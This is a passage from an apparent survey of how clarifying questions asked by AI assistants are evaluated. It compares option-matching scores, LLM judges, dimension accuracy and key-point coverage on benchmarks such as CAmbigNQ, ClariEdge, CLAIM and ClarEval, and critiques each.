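The questions also made people less careful. Two of the three responses each participant saw broke one of the stated requirements. With the smart lock, for instance, the assistant might recommend one that the user could install personally, as they wanted, but that would arrive a week after the deadline. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent less time reading each response, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted faulty responses more often when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when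 it didn't (43%).

In this experiment, the questions raised satisfaction but also made people more likely to accept a bad plan. That is a problem for defining a useful question by the satisfaction it produces, as Rahmani and colleagues do. Zheng and colleagues chose the best-rated of three candidate questions for every decision, so they compared good questions with no questions. Their results can't show whether users would notice the difference between a gold question and a generated one.

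## Scoring against a reference by content instead of wording

A human-written reference question can record what a request left out, even if its wording isn't worth imitating. Several newer scores therefore compare a question with the reference by the options it offers, the kind of information it asks for or its overall meaning, and mostly ignore the phrasing. This responds to a known problem with word-overlap scores. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, the 2023 paper that introduced CAmbigNQ, notes that MIMICS's creators had strongly discouraged using BLEU and ROUGE for clarifying questions because the scores correlate poorly with human evaluation.

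### Matching the options

Nearly every CAmbigNQ question has the form "Which version: A, B, or C?", so a program can easily extract the options. It pairs the generated options with the reference options one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm, and measures how much text each pair shares. If L is the length of the longest text that a generated option p and its partner r have in common, then

Option precision = Σ (L / length of p) / number of options offered

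Option recall = Σ (L / length of r) / number of reference options

Both sums run over all the pairs in the test set, and F1 combines the two measures as usual.

For the South Africa request, suppose the reference is "are you looking for pictures, a map or travel advice". The table gives scores for three candidates. An option counts as correct if it names the same thing as a reference option. BLEU and ROUGE are computed without smoothing, on text with punctuation removed.

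| Candidate | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Option precision | Option recall | Option F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| would you prefer travel advice, a map or pictures | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| are you looking for pictures, a map or population figures | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| are you looking for pictures | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first candidate gives the user the same choices as the reference, but in reverse order and after a different opening. It shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU-4 is 0, or only 0.30 with smoothing.

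In CAmbigNQ's version of the score, wording still matters within each option. For a request about "young Tom Riddle" in the Harry Potter films, one human editor had the option "young in series 2", and another suggested "the young Tom Riddle in Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets". Both are correct, but they share only the words "young" and "in". If the short option were scored against the long one, with length counted in words, its precision would be 2/4 and its recall 2/12. These figures follow the paper's appendix, which allows gaps between shared words. The main text describes an unbroken match, which would leave only one shared word.

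Two editors annotated each validation question, and their options matched exactly in 63.9% of cases. Since the editors worked from a model's drafts, two people writing from scratch would probably agree less. The paper doesn't compare option F1 with human ratings of usefulness.

### Letting a model judge the options

For ClariEdge, He and colleagues replaced the text matching with four judgments by Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta:

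1. Is the question open-ended?
2. Which options does it name?
3. Is each option a valid instance of the thing the user left unclear, such as a language or a park?
4. Is a given option the same as one in the other question's list?

Precision is the share of generated options that are valid, and recall is the share of reference options that the generated question includes. The judge accepts abbreviations and other names, so "UK" matches "United Kingdom".

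A valid option counts towards precision even if the reference lacks it. In the example about languages descended from Common Brittonic, the reference lists Welsh, Breton and Cornish, and a model offered Welsh, Cornish and Cumbric. Cumbric also descends from Common Brittonic, so precision is 3/3. Recall is 2/3 because the model left out Breton, and F1 is 0.80.

The validity check is rather lenient. The judge sees the user's request and the option, but not the retrieved documents, and its instructions mainly concern whether the option is the right type of thing. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks about park amenities "at the New York county", and the model offers Harriman State Park and three others. All four count as correct, but New York County is Manhattan, and none of the parks is there. The user may have meant a county somewhere in New York State, though.

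The check can also be too strict. The CAmbigNQ model that identified chairmen by the years they took office ("2017 or 2012") would probably still lose credit, because the judge has no documents linking those years to the chairmen. He et al. don't report comparing the four judgments with human ones.

Option matching corrects the score of the maps question, which got 0.90 on ROUGE-L against a reference about pictures. Its only option is valid, so its precision is 1, but its recall and F1 are 0. An F1 of 0 is right if the user's facet is given, but it is worse than the overlap score it replaces if the system has to choose a facet itself and users want maps as often as pictures. With yes-or-no questions, which make up most of ClariQ, the score depends on whether two people picked the same facet.

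### What precision and recall reveal about GPT-5.6 Sol

When questions list several options, the two numbers can show where a model goes wrong. He and colleagues compared prompted models with small models they fine-tuned on ClariEdge. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a fine-tuned version of IBM's Granite-4.1-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
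|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all requests | 92.6% | 73.4% | 81.9% |
| – conversation only | 90.1% | 80.7% | 85.1% |
| – with retrieved documents | 96.0% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| Fine-tuned Granite, all requests | 92.7% | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| – conversation only | 89.3% | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| – with retrieved documents | 96.3% | 90.7% | 93.4% |

Almost everything GPT-5.6 Sol offered was valid, but it left out about a quarter of the reference options. The two models performed almost identically when they had only the conversation. They differed when there were retrieved documents, where GPT-5.6 Sol missed more than a third of the reference options. A single overlap score would also have been lower, but a developer couldn't have told from it whether the model was inventing options, omitting them or just phrasing them differently.

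Some of the gap may reflect ClariEdge's house style, which has rules about when a reference should list options and when it should ask an open question. The prompted models received those rules in their instructions, while Granite also trained on thousands of examples. If GPT-5.6 Sol asked "Which one do you mean?" where the reference lists five names, it would lose recall even though many users could answer the question.

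These scores cover only the requests that a model correctly recognised as ambiguous, which were 97 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95 of 104 for Granite. Judging by its published accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol also asked unnecessary questions about roughly 96 of the 279 clear requests in the test set. Neither precision nor recall counts those questions.

### Asking about the right kind of information

Many requests don't have a list of options to match. Someone who asks for gift ideas has left out the budget, the occasion and the recipient's tastes. For CLAIM, Yang and colleagues therefore label the kind of information a question asks for, which they call its dimension, and have a language model judge whether the generated question has the same dimension as the reference. Each match scores 1 and each mismatch 0:

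Dimension accuracy = matching questions / all questions scored

Like CLAIM's embedding score, dimension accuracy covers only requests where the system chose to ask, but it separates systems much more clearly. On CLAMBER, it ranges from 28% to 64% across the 15 systems, whose embedding scores were almost the same. The two measures put 82 of the 105 pairs of systems in the same order. The trained CLAIM model ranks first on dimension accuracy and fifth on embedding similarity.

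If the judge decides correctly, stock openings and paraphrasing don't affect the score. But the reference covers only one dimension, and Yang and colleagues point out that a query can lack several kinds of information at once. If four dimensions are equally worth asking about, a system that picks one at random scores 25% on average, even though none of its questions is bad. CLAIM's 64% on CLAMBER therefore doesn't mean that 36% of its questions were useless.

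Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare CLAIM's output with that of other systems. GPT-5 received the user's query and two anonymous outputs, and chose a winner or declared a tie. Three experts and a group of general users made the same comparison on 100 sampled requests for each competing system. In both the human and GPT-5 judgments, CLAIM won more often than it lost against most systems, and ties were more common against the larger models.

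Nobody in that comparison saw a reference question or judged a dimension, so it doesn't directly validate dimension accuracy. At most, it is some evidence that a system with high dimension accuracy can also do well with people. The paper reports no agreement coefficient between GPT-5 and the human judges.

### Covering a list of required points

A longer answer key avoids the problem of a single dimension. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, built one for programming tasks by removing information on purpose. They took 750 clear problems and made three vague versions of each. One version drops the goal, another drops a constraint, and the third replaces a precise term with a loose one, so that "sort the list of dictionaries" becomes "organize the list of items". An agent (a model that carries out programming tasks) then has to find out what is missing. Its score is the share of the key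 points that its questions cover:

Key Question Coverage = key points covered / all key points

In the sorting example, GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Asking this counts as a success regardless of the wording.

Coverage is a form of recall, and no measure of precision balances it. Nothing in the formula penalizes excessive questions, although Li and colleagues write that the measure discourages them. An agent that asks twenty questions and covers both key points scores 1, the same as an agent that asks only the two questions needed. A second measure, the average number of turns an agent takes to recover each missing detail, does penalize slow questioning, but an agent can avoid that penalty by sending all twenty questions in one message.

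For multi-turn tests, a simulated user decides how to reply by looking for keywords in the agent's question. Li and colleagues checked this method on 200 turns by having GPT-4o judge whether each question asked for the missing information. The keyword matcher and GPT-4o agreed in 96.5% of cases (kappa 0.93). The matcher missed 5 of the 89 questions that GPT-4o accepted, for instance when an agent asked about "data hygiene" instead of "null values". It therefore still has BLEU's problem with paraphrase, though to a lesser extent.

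Both sides of that check are automatic, so no person checked the matching. Three senior engineers did review the answer key, meaning the tasks and dialogue scripts, and about 12% of the generated tasks had to be rewritten or thrown out. The 200 turns also came from two of the strongest agents, whose questions may be easier to match.

Coverage ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 for the agents' first messages but from 0.38 to 0.75 over whole conversations. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to poor handling of dialogue, but a point covered in the first message should still count at the end, so coverage can't fall as a conversation goes on. The agents must have opened the two tests differently, or the scoring differed, so it is safer to compare agents within one setting than across the two.

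The same idea could work for Qulac, since TREC has listed each topic's facets. With a key of four needs for the South Africa request, the pictures question and the maps question would each cover 1/4, so they would tie, as they do on information gain at 0.81 bits each. A question offering three of the needs would cover 3/4. Unlike the measures with a single correct facet, this one wouldn't penalize a system for choosing a different facet from the reference writer. But it would need a rule for open questions. ClarEval counts "Can you provide more details?" as a failure because it doesn't name anything specific, yet "what would you like to know about South Africa" gains the most information if the user answers it fully.

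### Judges that compare with a gold response

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the whole gold question, without extracting options or key points. The benchmark has 1,020 ambiguous requests of twelve types, each with a clarifying question. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 95% of the material, and two human annotators removed faulty items.

GPT-4.1 scores question quality from 0 to 5, given the user's request, the gold response and the candidate's response. The paper describes a 5 as a question that is fully appropriate for resolving the ambiguity. But the judge's instructions define a 5 as a response "semantically equivalent" to the gold response, and they allow credit only for what the gold response "explicitly or implicitly contains".

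A judge that compares content recognises paraphrases of the reference question, but it can still give a low score to a good question about something else. If the request is "Help me write a report", the reference question might be whether the report is academic, professional or personal. "What kind of report do you need, one for school, work or yourself?" should then get full marks despite its different wording. "What is the report about, and how long should it be?" would get a low score, even though the assistant needs to know the subject to write the report.

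GPT-3.5's ratings of reading-comprehension questions came closer to human ratings when Nguyen and colleagues showed it a reference. Using a reference to help the judge assess quality is better than making it the upper limit of what the judge may reward, as the ClarifyMT-Bench instructions do.

The score also mixes two abilities, deciding whether to ask and asking a good question. A system gets 0 if it answers the user directly when the gold response is a question. This may help explain why GPT-4.1 gave low scores to DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 had supplied about a quarter of the benchmark's material. DeepSeek-V3 asked a question in only 65% of first turns, compared with 89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest average quality score. If the scored sample includes direct answers, as the instructions suggest, much of the difference in "question quality" could come from whether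 the models asked at all.

Luo and colleagues also had people score the questions on the same scale, and their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.658 with GPT-4.1's. If that figure is for single questions, GPT-4.1 would put about 73% of pairs in the same order as people did, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. This is much better than BLEU's result on reading-comprehension questions. But people who follow the same rubric also reward similarity to the gold response, so the correlation shows that GPT-4.1 applies the rubric much as people do, not whether the rubric rewards useful questions.

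The kappa of 0.66 for the GPT-based judge in *Clarify or Answer* can't be compared directly with the Pearson correlation of 0.658, because a Pearson correlation, unlike kappa, can be high even if one judge always gives lower marks than the other. Two judges can also agree closely just because both follow a gold answer. For any such figure, developers should check whether the judges saw a reference and how they were told to use it.

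### From the right question to a better answer

A question can match the key perfectly and still achieve nothing if the system makes poor use of the reply. In ClarEval, GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the programming tasks from the vague descriptions and 89.0% once it had the missing information. However, the researchers supplied that information themselves and didn't test whether agents with higher coverage wrote more correct code.

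They did measure how many of the missing technical details each agent had recovered by the end of a conversation, and these scores didn't closely match the coverage scores. GPT-5 Coder came ninth of eleven on coverage over whole conversations, at 0.53, but first on recovered details, at 0.95. The two can differ because coverage concerns the user's broad intentions and recovery concerns technical constraints. Still, a developer who looked only at coverage would have ranked the agent that recovered the most details near the bottom.

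The CAmbigNQ paper follows its questions all the way to an answer. For each option in a generated question, a question-answering model receives the original request together with that option, as if the user had chosen it. The researchers then compare the set of answers with the correct ones, allowing for alternative names such as "MJ" for Michael Jordan. They tested three versions of a question generator, which differed in what they received besides the request and some relevant passages:

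| Extra input | BLEU-4 | Option precision | Option recall | Options offered | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.9 | 37.4 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 39.6 |
| predicted answers | 7.9 | 36.9 | 19.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| correct answers | 15.4 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 3.7 | 48.5 |

When the model was given the correct answers as input, BLEU-4 doubled. The option scores show that the model offered nearly twice as many options and that they were slightly less accurate than before. The references have 3.4 options on average, so a system that offers two can reach a recall of at most about 59%, even if both are always right. Option F1 (24.5, 25.1 and 34.3) ranks the three versions in the same order as answer F1. This supports option matching only mildly, because the first two versions barely differ and the third had an obvious advantage.

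Answer F1 doesn't depend on how a question words its options. "Which chairman: 2017 or 2012?" can receive full credit for those two chairmen if the years lead the answering model to the right people. But the score also depends on that model. Human-checked reference questions scored only 55.8, and when the generator offered 3.7 options per question, the model produced 2.5 different answers. It often gave the same answer when the simulated user chose a different option, so some good distinctions received no credit.
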